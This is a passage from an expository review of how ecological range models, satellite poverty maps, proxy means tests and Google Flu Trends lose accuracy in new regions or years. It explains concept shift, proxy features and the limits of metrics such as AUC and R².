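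To test climate layers, a researcher can generate several hundred artificial layers as smooth as the real ones, fit the model with each set and compare the real score with the artificial ones. If the real layers beat 95% of the artificial ones, they probably carry information that smoothness alone doesn't explain. But they may still be proxies. A rainfall map that happens to follow the chalk a snail depends on would also pass this test.

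Some studies use fake species instead of fake predictors. Journé, Barnagaud and colleagues (2019) report the result in their title, *Correlative climatic niche models predict real and virtual species distributions equally well*. In *The effects of climate change on Australia's only endemic Pokémon*, Warren (2021) applied range models to a cartoon creature and used repeated random simulations to estimate how much bias a study's design introduces into its forecasts.

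Despite these warnings, *Diversity Hotspots and Vulnerability of Pine Species in the Sierra Madre Occidental* (2025) describes its 19 models as accurate partly because their AUCs exceed 0.7, although four were not significantly better than a random prediction.

### Three weeds on other continents

Invasive plants allow a much harder test, because people have carried the same species to several continents. Matsui (2026), in *Assessing the Transferability of Species Distribution Models*, studied *Oxalis latifolia* (native to the Americas), *Digitaria sanguinalis* (Europe) and *Amaranthus retroflexus* (North America). Matsui trained models on eight climate inputs with Maxent, a widely used program for range modelling. The records came either from a plant's native region alone or from that region and one or more invaded regions. Each model then predicted the plant's range in an invaded region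 that had contributed no training data. There were ten pairs of plant and target region, each with four or eight training sets, for a total of 56 predictions.

Every model scored well in random cross-validation within the training regions, with AUCs between 0.80 and 0.89. In the target regions, AUC ranged from 0.53, little better than guessing, to 0.95. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.12, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In nine of the ten pairs, at least one training set produced a model with an AUC of 0.80 or more in the target region, but the cross-validation scores did not help identify it.

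Unfamiliar climates don't seem to account for the failures. Matsui found no sign that predictions for *Oxalis* and *Amaranthus* were worse where more of the target region had a climate absent from the training data, yet the AUCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.94. A check that uses only the inputs, such as the area of applicability, would probably have given little warning.

The measures of accuracy also gave inconsistent results. Matsui calculated the continuous Boyce index, which tests whether presences become more frequent as predicted suitability rises. It moves a window along the suitability scale and, at each position, divides the window's share of all presences by its share of all cells. The index is the rank correlation between this ratio and predicted suitability, so it runs from −1 to 1. It was at least 0.94 in cross-validation but ranged from −0.43 to 1.00 in the target regions, where its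 correlation with AUC was only 0.40. A few cells can lower the index sharply. In 26 of the 56 predictions, the window with the highest predicted suitability contained no presences, but it also contained no more than ten cells.

Matsui proposed a third measure, the correlation between the transferred model's map and the map from a second model trained on the target region. To compare the three measures, Matsui took 36 cases in which one model had predicted two regions and correlated the higher score in each pair with the lower. The correlation was 0.83 for the new measure, 0.63 for AUC and 0.43 for the Boyce index, so the new measure seems to be the best of the three for predicting a model's score in one region from its score in another.

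Sorting each pair into a larger and a smaller score, though, inflates all three correlations. Even if the two scores are unrelated draws from a normal distribution, the larger and the smaller have a correlation of about 0.47. The Boyce result is no better than unrelated scores could produce, and the AUC result is not far above that level. The new measure's result is clearly higher, but the measure compares two Maxent maps, so it counts any error they share as agreement. A high score in one region also doesn't guarantee a high score in the other, since nine of the 24 models that reached 0.7 in one region fell below 0.7 in the other.

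Three plants are a small sample, but Matsui cites similar results from Petitpierre and colleagues for 50 invasive plants. Across ten ways of choosing the inputs, the average Boyce index in cross-validation never fell below 0.75, while the lowest value in the invaded regions was −0.96.

Other evidence suggests that climate models do learn something that transfers. Roberts and Hamann (2012) tested twelve kinds of model on 24 tree species of western North America. The median AUC was 0.90 in cross-validation and 0.78 in regions left out of training. They also ran the models with past climates and compared the results with 931 palaeoecological records between 6,000 and 21,000 years old, which gave a median AUC of 0.75. A painting stays the same while the climate changes, so a model fitted to one could not have predicted how a range moved.

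### Why a causal climate variable can transfer badly

Winter cold kills many plants, so winter temperature can be a causal feature of a plant's range. But the range also depends on seed dispersal, competitors and human activity, which the environmental layers usually omit. Let s(c) be the share of cells with climate c that could support the plant, and r(c) the share of those cells that the plant has reached and still occupies. The plant then occurs in a share s(c)r(c) of the cells with climate c. Records from one region can be used to estimate only this product, not s(c) or r(c) separately.

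For example, suppose 80% of cells could support the plant in both a mild and a cool zone. In its native region, mountains cut off most of the cool zone, so the plant occupies 90% of the suitable mild cells but only 10% of the suitable cool ones. It therefore occurs in 72% of all mild cells and 8% of all cool cells, and a model fitted to these records would rate mild cells as nine times as suitable. If traders take the seeds to a continent without such a barrier, the plant may eventually occupy 72% of the cells in each zone. The model would then underestimate the plant's occurrence in the cool zone by a factor of nine, even though the plant's cold tolerance has not changed. This is concept shift caused by an unmeasured variable. More records from the native region would reduce the model's uncertainty without correcting the error.

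Competitors have the same effect if a taller grass keeps the plant off wet soil in its native region but doesn't grow on the new continent. Past human pressure can even reverse a species' apparent preference. If hunters wiped out a predator in the warm lowlands and it survived only in the mountains, a model will associate it with cold and steep slopes and rate the lowlands unsuitable for reintroduction.

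Modellers commonly assume that a species already occupies all the places it can live in. Matsui had some support for this assumption, because records up to 1970 already showed the three weeds in the main areas where they occur now. The assumption is hard to check fully because nobody knows a real species' true relationship to its environment. *Do pseudo-absence selection strategies influence species distribution models and their predictions?* avoids this problem by simulating a species whose range depends only on climate. Modelling methods can then be compared against a known answer, but the simulation leaves out the competitors and history that can make a model predict poorly in a new region.

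### From one biodiversity survey to another

Governments and companies also want maps of whole ecological communities, for example of how many species live in a place. Two studies tested such predictions with PREDICTS, a database of hundreds of field surveys from around the world.

Jung (2022), in *Predictability and transferability of local biodiversity environment relationships*, predicted local biodiversity from satellite measures of plant greenness and of variation in reflected light. Jung fitted regressions within surveys and tested them on held-out sites from the same survey, then on sites from a different survey that sampled the same broad group of organisms by comparable methods. The error was the difference between the predicted and observed values divided by their sum. For the number of species, it averaged 19.1% within surveys (equivalent to a prediction about 1.5 times too high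 or too low) and 43.3% between them (about 2.5 times). Predictions of which species occur together were poor even within surveys, with an error of 49.3%, which rose to 67.9% between surveys.

Errors were lowest for plants and fungi. Plants partly cause greenness, whereas for a mammal or a reptile it is at best a proxy for food and shelter. The average error rose by about 21 percentage points for both mammals and reptiles when Jung applied the models to other surveys.

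*Actionable inference for biodiversity change hinges on representative data and model design*, by Nyström, Smith and colleagues, predicted the average abundance of species at 24,861 sites from inputs that are more plausibly causes, including land use, population density, roads and climate. Two of the models let the effects of these inputs vary by biome (a broad ecological zone such as savanna) and by either world region or group of organisms. When the test sites came from surveys that were also in the training data, the two models' predictions had rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.45 with observed abundance, and R² values of 0.16 and 0.17. When the researchers held out whole surveys, the correlations fell to 0.13 and 0.16, and R² fell to −0.24 and −0.28.

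The held-out surveys had different environmental conditions, but Nyström and colleagues concluded that changes in how biodiversity responds to those conditions probably hurt predictions more. Because surveys count different organisms in different ways, the researchers had to divide each survey's values by its maximum. A value of 0.5 can therefore describe very different communities, which may also have made predictions worse.

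A simpler model that assumed the same effects everywhere lost little accuracy between surveys, but only because its R² was near zero from the start. Its estimates of the average effects still agreed with earlier research that most kinds of land use reduce biodiversity. Clearing a forest for crops can cause biodiversity loss on average without being a good predictor of how much a particular site will lose. Nyström and colleagues therefore consider global models of this kind suitable mainly for broad patterns. However, the best-known indicators built on similar models come as maps with cells between 300 m and 1 km across.

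## Satellite wealth maps across African countries and decades

Governments and aid agencies need to know where poor people live, but much of Africa has little recent data on wealth. Censuses are rare, and household surveys such as the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) visit only a sample of places. Running the DHS annually in a single country costs $1.5 million to $2 million, according to *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Satellites photograph every village, so researchers use the images to map wealth where survey data is missing. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) reports that such maps have already helped direct social assistance in Togo, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Malawi.

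Wealth can change faster than a forest or a species' range, so a useful wealth model has to work in a new decade as well as a new country.

### How models predict wealth from images

Survey interviewers rarely have time to measure a household's income, so they ask whether the household owns a radio or a bicycle and what its floor is made of. Principal components analysis turns the answers into one number, the asset wealth index, by finding the weighted sum of the answers that varies most between households. Assets that often occur together get large weights. In Mexico, Aiken and colleagues built an index from twelve assets that captured 34% of the variation in who owned what. Models usually predict the average index of a village or neighbourhood.

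The first satellite predictor was brightness at night, which tracks economic activity well for whole countries. It does less well locally because a pixel in commonly used night-light images is about 500 m across, and because the poorest regions are so dark that brightness hardly varies between their villages (Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026, *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*).

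Daytime images show more detail, but a neural network needs many labelled examples to learn from them, and few villages have been surveyed. In 2016, Jean and colleagues got around this by first training a network to predict night-time brightness, which is known everywhere, from daytime images. The features it learned then helped to predict wealth in five African countries, as *Learning Multidimensional Urban Poverty Representation with Satellite Imagery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes. Newer networks learn from unlabelled images. In either case, the network condenses an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a simpler model converts the embedding into a wealth estimate.

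### Roofs, roads and lamps

Most of what these images show is an effect of wealth or merely accompanies it. Metal roofs and lamps, for example, are mostly effects. A road can raise a village's income, but it may have been built because the village was already prosperous, and an image doesn't show which came first.

Many surveys count roof material as part of the wealth index, so a charity that gave every family a metal roof would raise the index directly, even if the families' incomes stayed the same. Whether a roof is a causal feature therefore depends on whether the outcome is the index or the living standard it is meant to measure.

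Visible features that result from wealth, such as electric lighting, are especially misleading when someone uses a wealth map to evaluate a programme. Suppose an agency brings electricity to a district and then uses a satellite model to see whether wealth has risen. The new lamps will raise the predicted wealth by about as much as lighting is usually associated with, even if nobody earns more.

Light can also be misleading without any intervention. Park and colleagues point out that industrial zones and major infrastructure are bright but may have few residents, while dense informal settlements look like urban development but can be very poor. Their model, trained on Phnom Penh, Dhaka and Cape Town, also used building size and the distance to schools, hospitals, banks and town halls. They tried to remove misleading light sources with what they called a backdoor adjustment, which in causal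 inference means holding shared causes fixed. They kept the parts of each image that mattered most to a model of building size, which they labelled causal, and replaced the rest with neighbouring parts before training on brightness.

The label overstates the method, since part of an image can affect a model's prediction without affecting anyone's wealth. The adjustment also made little difference. In Phnom Penh, R² was 0.489 with it and 0.480 without it.

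### How much is just town against countryside

Towns are richer than the countryside in most countries and are easy to recognise from above, so a model could predict wealth fairly well by measuring how built-up a place is. Aiken and colleagues tested this in ten countries on four continents, including Kenya and Nigeria. They trained a linear model on a standard set of image features from three quarters of the places, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Some test places had surveyed neighbours, so accuracy in unsurveyed districts may be lower, as it was for the forest maps.

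Nationwide R² ranged from 0.47 to 0.70. The rank correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth, which is 1 if the model puts all places in the right order, ranged from 0.71 to 0.83. In every country, the rank correlation was substantially lower within towns, within the countryside or within both.

Aiken and colleagues then trained a second model on the same images to predict only whether a place was urban, and used its output as a wealth estimate. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's predictions and surveyed wealth.

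| Country | Model trained on wealth | Model trained on urban or rural |
|---|---|---|
| Honduras | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Indonesia | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Peru | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Philippines | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Nigeria | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Colombia | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Kenya | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Mexico | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| India | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| United States | 0.71 | 0.24 |

In Honduras, Indonesia and Peru, a model that had never seen any wealth data ranked places by wealth almost as well as one trained on wealth. It did much worse in India and the United States, so the images there must carry much other information about wealth. In Nigeria, the model ranked places by wealth better than the survey's own urban label, which has a rank correlation of only 0.58 with wealth. This is probably because the model's score measures how built-up a place is and can separate a dense city centre from the edge of a small town, while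 the label has only two values.

### What this does to aid

Aiken and colleagues simulated a programme that gives aid to the fifth of places with the lowest predicted wealth. Nationwide, between 54% and 71% of the places chosen were truly among the poorest fifth, depending on the country. The range was 46% to 65% when aid was targeted to the poorest fifth of urban places, and 38% to 73% for rural places. The accuracy reported for a whole country is therefore not a reliable guide for an agency that plans to work only in cities.

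The errors also shifted aid between urban and rural areas. In Peru, 97.4% of the poorest fifth of places in the survey were rural, compared with 92.4% of the places chosen using satellite predictions. When nearly all the poorest places are rural, prediction errors can lower the rural share much more than they can raise it. Rural areas also got too little aid in seven other countries, by one to four percentage points.

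The Philippines had the opposite problem. The model selected too many rural places, which made up 93.6% of its selections but 90.3% of the poorest places. Wealth and urbanisation are less closely related in the Philippines than in most of the other countries, and a model that treats buildings as a sign of wealth will miss poor neighbourhoods in cities. The same pattern appeared in the United States, where the relationship is even weaker. To check whether any inaccurate map would do this, Aiken and colleagues added random errors of the same size to the surveyed wealth. In both countries, these errors shifted aid towards towns instead.

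One simple correction shifts all urban predictions by one amount and all rural predictions by another, so that their averages match the survey. This moved aid towards rural areas everywhere. It often helped where rural areas had been getting too little, but it could make the allocation worse in the Philippines and the United States. Setting separate urban and rural cut-offs, based on how many poor places the survey found in each area type, worked in all ten countries. Both corrections required official urban and rural labels for every mapped place. They helped little when the labels were predicted from the images, probably because those labels repeat information already in the wealth predictions.

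### Order and level in a new country

A model can rank the villages of a new country correctly and still overestimate the wealth of all of them. This error lowers R² but doesn't affect the squared correlation, r². Suppose a model's predictions have an r² of 0.65 and are correctly scaled, but are all shifted upward by the same amount. R² then equals 0.65 minus the square of that shift, measured in standard deviations of wealth. A shift of half a standard deviation lowers R² to 0.40, and a shift of 0.81 standard deviations lowers it to zero.

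Zheng and colleagues reported both R² and the squared correlation, r², for their model, Tempov, on surveys from 34 African countries. When they trained it on all the countries, including other places in the test country and year, R² was 0.63 and r² was 0.68. When they left the test country out of training, r² stayed above 0.65, but the predicted wealth levels drifted. Evidently, the visible signs of wealth were similar enough across borders to rank places, but the amount of wealth that went with them differed between countries.

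A programme for the poorest fifth of one country's villages only needs the villages ranked correctly by wealth. Dividing a budget between two countries or applying a fixed poverty line also requires accurate wealth levels. A small local survey can correct a constant error in the predicted levels, but this correction leaves a wrong ranking unchanged. PovertyMap, a benchmark discussed later, also tests models in African countries absent from their training data.

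Rankings of places don't always transfer well either. Park and colleagues trained models in one of their three cities and tested them in another, predicting the number of poor people in each district. Within a single city, the model based on night lights had correlations of 0.59 to 0.67. In a new city its average correlation was 0.318, and the fuller model reached only 0.384. Ranking the districts of one city is harder than ranking places across a country, because a model can't use the contrast between town and countryside. Each city had only 41 to 102 districts, so these correlations are rough.

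### Levels and changes

The hardest test for a wealth map is whether it can find the places that grew richer or poorer. A map can have a high R² in each of two years and still fail this test. Suppose wealth is the sum of a fixed place effect with variance 9 and a yearly effect with variance 1 that is independent from year to year. A model that predicts only the place effect has a mean squared error of 1 out of a total variance of 10, so its R² is 0.9 in both years. The place effect cancels in the change between years, leaving the difference between two yearly effects, which has variance 2. The model predicts no change anywhere, so its mean squared error for change is also 2, and its R² for change is 0.

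A second model captures both parts of wealth but adds an error with variance 1 that is the same for a given place every year. For example, it might always overestimate the wealth of the village beside the cement works. Its R² is also 0.9 in each year, but its R² for change is 1 because the error cancels. Measuring accuracy on levels is therefore not enough to tell the two models apart.

Ordinary satellite models seem to resemble the first one. Aiken and colleagues used images from 2019 for all ten countries, although the surveys dated from 2010 to 2019, and found no clear relationship between accuracy and the gap in time. Colombia, with a survey from 2010, had the highest R². A model that predicts wealth this well from images taken nine years later must be using features that hardly change, such as the location of cities. Such features are fine for mapping lasting differences, but they cannot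 show what happened between the survey and the images.

### Tempov's test on repeated censuses

Zheng and colleagues designed Tempov to follow changes. They first trained it on three million pairs of Landsat images from about 250,000 settlements, without any wealth data. Each pair shows one place in two seasons of the same year, and the network learns to give the two images similar embeddings. A field that turns from brown to green after the rains should then have little effect on the prediction. This training removes seasonal differences, but it does not separate lasting changes that reflect wealth from those that don't, such as a new reservoir. That separation has to come from the second stage, in which they adjusted the network to predict surveyed wealth.

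Malawi took censuses in 2008 and 2018 and Mozambique in 2007 and 2017, so both countries have wealth data for the same places a decade apart. Wealth changed enough over the decade that using the older census as the prediction for the newer one gave an R² of 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique.

With full training data from the censuses, Tempov's R² for wealth levels averaged 0.87 and 0.85 in Malawi's two census years, and 0.74 and 0.73 in Mozambique's. Its R² for the change over the decade averaged 0.69 in Malawi and 0.46 in Mozambique. The other models, which included a standard image network and five large pretrained models, lost much more accuracy from levels to change, and often fell close to chance. Tempov's results for change can't be explained by a nationwide rise in wealth alone, because predicting only that rise would give an R² of 0.

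These results used plentiful data from both years, but a government that wants to measure change since its last census doesn't have that. In a harder test, Zheng and colleagues gave the model the whole recent census but only 5% of the older one. R² for change fell to 0.31 in Malawi and 0.29 in Mozambique, which was still better than the competing methods. They also trained Tempov on one year and applied it directly to images from up to a decade later. It kept much of its accuracy if the first year had a full census, and lost more if that year had only a sparse survey. Adding 5% of the data from the new year recovered much of the lost accuracy.

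The developers ran these comparisons themselves, and the change results come from only two neighboring countries. An independent test in other countries would be stronger evidence.

Even a perfect R² for change would not show that the model relies on causes, because new roofs can predict rising wealth even if they are a result of it. The results therefore don't indicate what a government should build, but they do suggest that the relationship between appearance and wealth was stable enough over a decade to be useful in these two countries.

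Zheng and colleagues looked for explanations of the changes in wealth that Tempov predicted across Africa between 2015 and 2025. Local temperature trends and nearby conflict predicted those changes better than national factors such as the quality of institutions, but they warned that the estimates need not be causal. The wealth changes were also themselves predictions from satellite images. Hotter weather dries out vegetation, which changes the images and might therefore change predicted wealth where actual wealth stayed the same.

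### How poverty scores age

Survey-based predictions also go out of date. Many aid programmes in poorer countries choose households with a proxy means test, a formula that estimates how poor a household is from a short list of facts about it. Officials fit the formula to a detailed survey, then collect the same facts from every applicant. Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023), in *Moving targets*, studied when such a formula needs updating. Using nationwide surveys from six low- and middle-income countries, they found that its predictions become less accurate over time.

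A household's wealth score may be out of date because the recorded facts have changed, for instance if the family has sold its motorbike. The formula can also go out of date. Owning a mobile phone was a sign of wealth when phones were rare, but it is a weak sign once most families have one. Updating the facts for every household won't fix this second problem, which is called concept shift.

Sudden shocks cause a third kind of failure. Suppose the poverty line is 100 and a drought cuts a family's consumption from 110 to 88. The family is now poor, but its house, schooling and size are the same, so its score doesn't change. Researchers at the World Bank found that this produces a large bias in estimates of national poverty, and that more sophisticated machine learning doesn't help, because the inputs don't reflect the shock. In terms of the earlier example, the formula captures the place effect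 but misses the yearly part.

Choosing the model that is most accurate on existing data does not protect against errors in other years. The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* draws this lesson from a global contest in estimating poverty and concludes that selecting the right model can be as hard as building it.

Evidence from Burkina Faso suggests how quickly scores can lose accuracy. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) describes a comparison by Hillebrecht and colleagues between a proxy means test and the communities' own rankings. The test was initially better at identifying households with low consumption. Both methods then lost accuracy, but the test lost it faster, and after one year the community rankings were more accurate. One reason was that the communities implicitly gave more weight to characteristics that predicted future poverty.

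*A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* also criticises how officials typically update the formula, which is to refit it from scratch to a new survey and discard what earlier surveys showed. Bayesian updating would start from the old weights and move them only as far as the new data justify. Zheng and colleagues did something similar with images. They trained Tempov on Malawi's 2008 census and then adjusted it with parts of a 2016 survey. The first few surveyed places improved accuracy most, and with 144 places, a tenth of the survey, Tempov matched the accuracy that rival pretrained models achieved with the full survey.

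### Deciding where the map is too uncertain

An R² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance in wealth unexplained, so the typical error is half the standard deviation of wealth. If errors are roughly normal, the range that should contain a village's true wealth with 90% probability is half as wide as it would be if we knew only the average. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, measured this uncertainty across about 68,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. Their model used Landsat images and night lights to predict an asset index from 0 to 100, and reached an R² of 0.75. The median 90% interval was 28.7 points wide. Around the average score, an interval that wide would run from households with basic floors and few durable possessions to households with televisions and refrigerators.

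The model's 90% intervals were too narrow and contained only 79.5% of the true values. Pettersson and colleagues corrected them with conformal prediction, using surveyed neighbourhoods held out of training. For each neighbourhood, they calculated how far the true value lay outside the model's interval, counting the distance as negative if the value lay inside. They widened every interval by roughly the 90th percentile of these distances. The corrected intervals contained 90.0% of the true values.

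Aid decisions usually depend on whether a neighbourhood falls below a poverty line. With the line set at 20 points, the plain predictions misclassified 20% of the neighbourhoods below it and 13% of those above it. Pettersson and colleagues built a classifier that leaves a neighbourhood unclassified when the evidence is weak, and set it to keep each kind of error to at most 5%. It met both limits and still classified 69% of neighbourhoods.

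They then simulated an aid programme in 17 countries, each time using a model trained only on other countries and calibrated with a small local survey. The programme pays neighbourhoods that are clearly poor, excludes those that are clearly not, and surveys the rest. It delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood than either paying everyone or surveying everyone. However, the simulated budget was exactly the cost of surveying every neighbourhood, so a programme that did so would have had no money left for aid. The advantage over surveying everyone would be smaller with a larger budget or cheaper surveys.

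The 90% guarantee is also only an average. If 60% of neighbourhoods are rural, the intervals could contain the true value for 96% of rural neighbourhoods and 81% of urban ones and still meet the target. The guarantee holds only if the calibration neighbourhoods resemble those where the programme will operate, so it does not apply when the calibration survey is old or from another country. Pettersson and colleagues therefore treat the intervals on their map of Africa for 2021 as merely descriptive. They recommend paying for a small, recent survey in each region where predictions will guide decisions, and repeating it as conditions change.

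## Google Flu Trends

A proxy for illness can go out of date within weeks, rather than over years as a proxy for poverty does. From 2008 to 2015, Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, produces the official figures from weekly clinic reports. These figures give the share of visits by patients with influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The CDC publishes them one to two weeks late, whereas Google could count searches within about a day.

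Flu searches are mostly an anti-causal feature, because illness leads people to search. But healthy people search too, and what they type depends on the season, the news and the search engine.

### How Google chose the searches

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, counted 50 million of the most common US searches week by week. They divided each count by all the searches made in the same place that week, so that growth in Google's use would not look like an epidemic. Their model was

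logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ logit(Q) + ε,

where P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches related to flu, and ε is the error. The logit of a share p is ln(p/(1 − p)).

To decide which searches belonged in Q, Ginsberg and colleagues tested each of the 50 million on its own in nine regions, using 128 weeks of CDC data for each region. They fitted the model to 96 weeks, correlated its estimates with the CDC's figures for the other 32, and repeated this until every week had been held out. This gave each search 36 correlations, and they ranked the searches by their average correlation. They then added up the highest-ranked searches, and the sum of the top 45 gave the best fit on held-out data.

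The 45 searches concerned flu complications, cold remedies, symptoms and similar topics. The final model used one equation for all nine regions, fitted to 1,152 data points. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures over 42 later weeks not used to build it.

### Fifty million candidates

When researchers choose from this many candidates, a close fit is weak evidence. If all 50 million searches were random noise and the 128 weeks were independent, the best search would still have a correlation of about 0.46 with flu. But flu rises and falls smoothly, and the 128 weeks covered only four flu seasons, so they contain far less information than 128 independent observations. If they were equivalent to 15, the best noise series would have a correlation of about 0.95. Holding out weeks doesn't prevent this, because the researchers ranked the searches by how well they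 did on the held-out weeks.

Requiring a fit in nine regions removes most accidents of this kind, since a random series is unlikely to match flu nine times, but it doesn't remove searches that follow the calendar. Americans play high school basketball in winter in every region, so searches about it rise and fall with flu. Basketball was among the topics just below the cut, and 19 of the 55 searches ranked 46th to 100th had nothing to do with flu. Adding the 81st search, "oscar nominations", sharply reduced the fit.

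All of the top 45 searches looked related to flu. But other winter infections also lead people to search for cough remedies or the symptoms of bronchitis, so even a sensible search can partly be a proxy for winter. The 42 later weeks were a poor test of this because flu came in winter that year too. The CDC published no figures outside the flu season at the time, so the model had never been fitted to summer data.

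### The missed wave of 2009

A new strain of flu, H1N1, spread through the United States in the spring of 2009, but Google's estimates barely rose. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared how far the estimates and the official figures rose above the normal level for the time of year. Google's estimates rose 3% as much as the official figures nationally and 2% as much in New York City. In the city's worst week, 14.3% of emergency visits were for flu-like illness, while Google's highest estimate was 1.4%.

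Correlation was a poor measure of this failure. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and the CDC, found a national correlation of only 0.29 between Google's estimates and the official figures during the first wave, after excluding two weeks of exceptional news coverage. Olson and colleagues, whose study period began about a month later, found a squared correlation of 0.91. In New York City the squared correlation was 0.78, but Google's estimate rose by only half a percentage point when the official figure rose by ten.

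Cook and colleagues traced much of the underestimate to searches about complications such as pneumonia, which made up 42% of the model's search volume. Searches for flu symptoms kept pace with illness during the pandemic, while searches for symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia fell well behind. The same amount of flu was now accompanied by fewer of the searches in the model, which is concept shift. Cook and colleagues also suggested that people with flu may search differently in summer, and that worried people may have gone to the doctor with milder illness, which would raise the official figure.

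Google launched a new model on 24 September 2009, fitted partly to data from the pandemic's first months. It used about 160 searches instead of about 40. The share of the model's search volume that was about flu symptoms rose from 8% to 69%, while the share about complications and their symptoms fell from 48% to 17%. The new model's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the official figures for the first wave, but it had been trained on data from that wave. The autumn wave was a fairer test, and the model followed it closely at the national level. In New York City its estimates peaked three weeks too early.

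### Too high for two years

The new model's national estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. The size of the errors varied with the season, and one week's error predicted the next.

Google's engineers saw little wrong with the estimates before the winter of 2012–13. *Google Disease Trends*, by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, gives the largest national error up to then as 1.13 percentage points. Google's estimate that week was 2.86%, nearly two thirds higher than the CDC's figure of 1.74%. A year later, in the week of 13 January 2013, Google estimated 10.56% and the CDC reported 4.52%.

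Olson and colleagues found that Google Flu Trends had overestimated that season's excess illness by a factor of 2.7 nationally, 2.1 in the Mid-Atlantic states and 3.0 in New York City, although the squared correlations were 0.90, 0.86 and 0.94. As with the wealth maps, a model can rank observations nearly correctly and be far off on their level, which a health department needs to know when deciding how much vaccine to stock.

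### National, regional and city accuracy

The table shows the squared correlation Olson and colleagues found between Google's estimates and the official figures, for the weeks used to fit each model and for later weeks.

| Area | Original model, fitted weeks | Original model, later weeks | Updated model, fitted weeks | Updated model, later weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
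| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| New York | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The original model lost the most accuracy in New York, where the spring wave was far worse than in most of the country. The failure was partly obscured in national figures, which averaged New York with places that had little flu. The updated model did better in New York after fitting than before, probably because the fitted weeks included the spring wave. It still underestimated that wave in New York by about 70%. The two New York rows aren't strictly comparable, because the original model gave estimates only for the state and the updated one for the city.

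Other local comparisons also vary widely. *Google Flu Trends Spatial Variability Validated Against Emergency Department Influenza-Related Visits* reports correlations between 0.67 and 0.93 for 19 US cities. State-level errors were usually larger than those for the surrounding regions, especially in states with small populations, where there were fewer searches to count.

### Seasonal terms, news and the search engine

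Seasonal searches could explain why Google missed an epidemic in spring. The original ranking shows that the selection method favoured such searches, and Cook and colleagues found that some of the chosen ones didn't rise with the pandemic. Google never published the full list of 45 searches, so the number that mainly tracked winter has to be inferred. Seasonal searches don't explain the overestimates of 2012–13 well, because a search that only follows the calendar should peak at about the same height every winter.

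Google blamed news coverage of flu for the model's overestimates. Copeland and colleagues give direct evidence that coverage can affect searches. When the New York Times printed one of the model's search queries in 2008, traffic on that query rose immediately. Google had a filter for sudden spikes, most of which lasted three to seven days, but it did not catch searches that stayed high for a whole season. Nature's *When Google got flu wrong* notes that New York State declared a public health emergency in January 2013, which may have led many healthy people to search for flu. It is less certain that coverage caused most of the error, and a panic in one winter can't explain overestimates that had begun in 2011.

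Changes to the search engine fit that timing better. Google announced in June 2011 that it was suggesting additional searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Either change could increase flu searches without any increase in illness. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014) argues that such changes probably caused at least part of the problem. This too is an inference, because outsiders couldn't rerun the model with the old search engine. Yang and Santillana (2015) point out in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* that Google never released the raw data needed to reproduce its estimates.

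Google's retraining experiment roughly indicates how much of the error came from an outdated fit. Cook and colleagues had described the 2009 revision as a planned annual update, but Google then left the model alone because it was performing well. When Copeland and colleagues refitted it to data from 2003 to 2012, the estimate for the week of 13 January 2013 fell from 10.56% to 8.21%, which removed about two fifths of the error. A different method, elastic net, gives each search its own weight and shrinks the less useful weights towards zero. It brought the estimate down to 5.82%, still 1.3 points too high. Google made these comparisons after seeing that season's errors, so they are weak evidence of how the new method would do in the next season.

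### Correcting the estimates with official counts

A persistent error is easy to correct. Suppose the latest official figure is 2% and Google's estimate for the same week was 3%. If that ratio still holds, a modeller can cut this week's estimate from 4.5% to 3%. In one comparison, using weeks outside the fitting period, Google's mean absolute error was 0.486 percentage points, while a simple projection from old CDC figures and the time of year had an error of 0.311. A model that combined the projection's inputs with Google's estimates and recent errors reduced this to 0.232, so the searches contained information that the old figures lacked.

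Other researchers reached the same conclusion with continually refitted models. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports that adding Google's estimates to past flu levels reduced the error on new weeks by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much history the model used. Yang and Santillana's model, ARGO, combines past flu levels with searches and allows for changes in how people search. They report that ARGO outperformed even the latest version of Google Flu Trends, although ARGO used only the lower-quality search data that Google makes public.

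Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argued that critics had used an unfair standard. The critics had compared Google's estimates with the CDC's final figures, but clinics report late, so officials at the time had only a partial count. Kandula and Shaman measured the errors of both the estimates and the partial counts for the country and ten regions. Neither was perfect, but Google's estimates were clearly less accurate. Leaving out 2012–13, their mean squared error was 0.364, compared with 0.143 for the partial counts.

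They then corrected Google's estimates with a random forest that they refitted every week. Its inputs were the official figures for the last three weeks and Google's estimates for those weeks and the current one. Over four seasons, this reduced the mean squared error by 44%, from 0.382 to 0.215. A forecast from official figures alone had an error of 0.301. In 2012–13 the correction cut Google's error by 89%, from 5.753 to 0.617, but the forecast from official figures alone did better that season, at 0.431.

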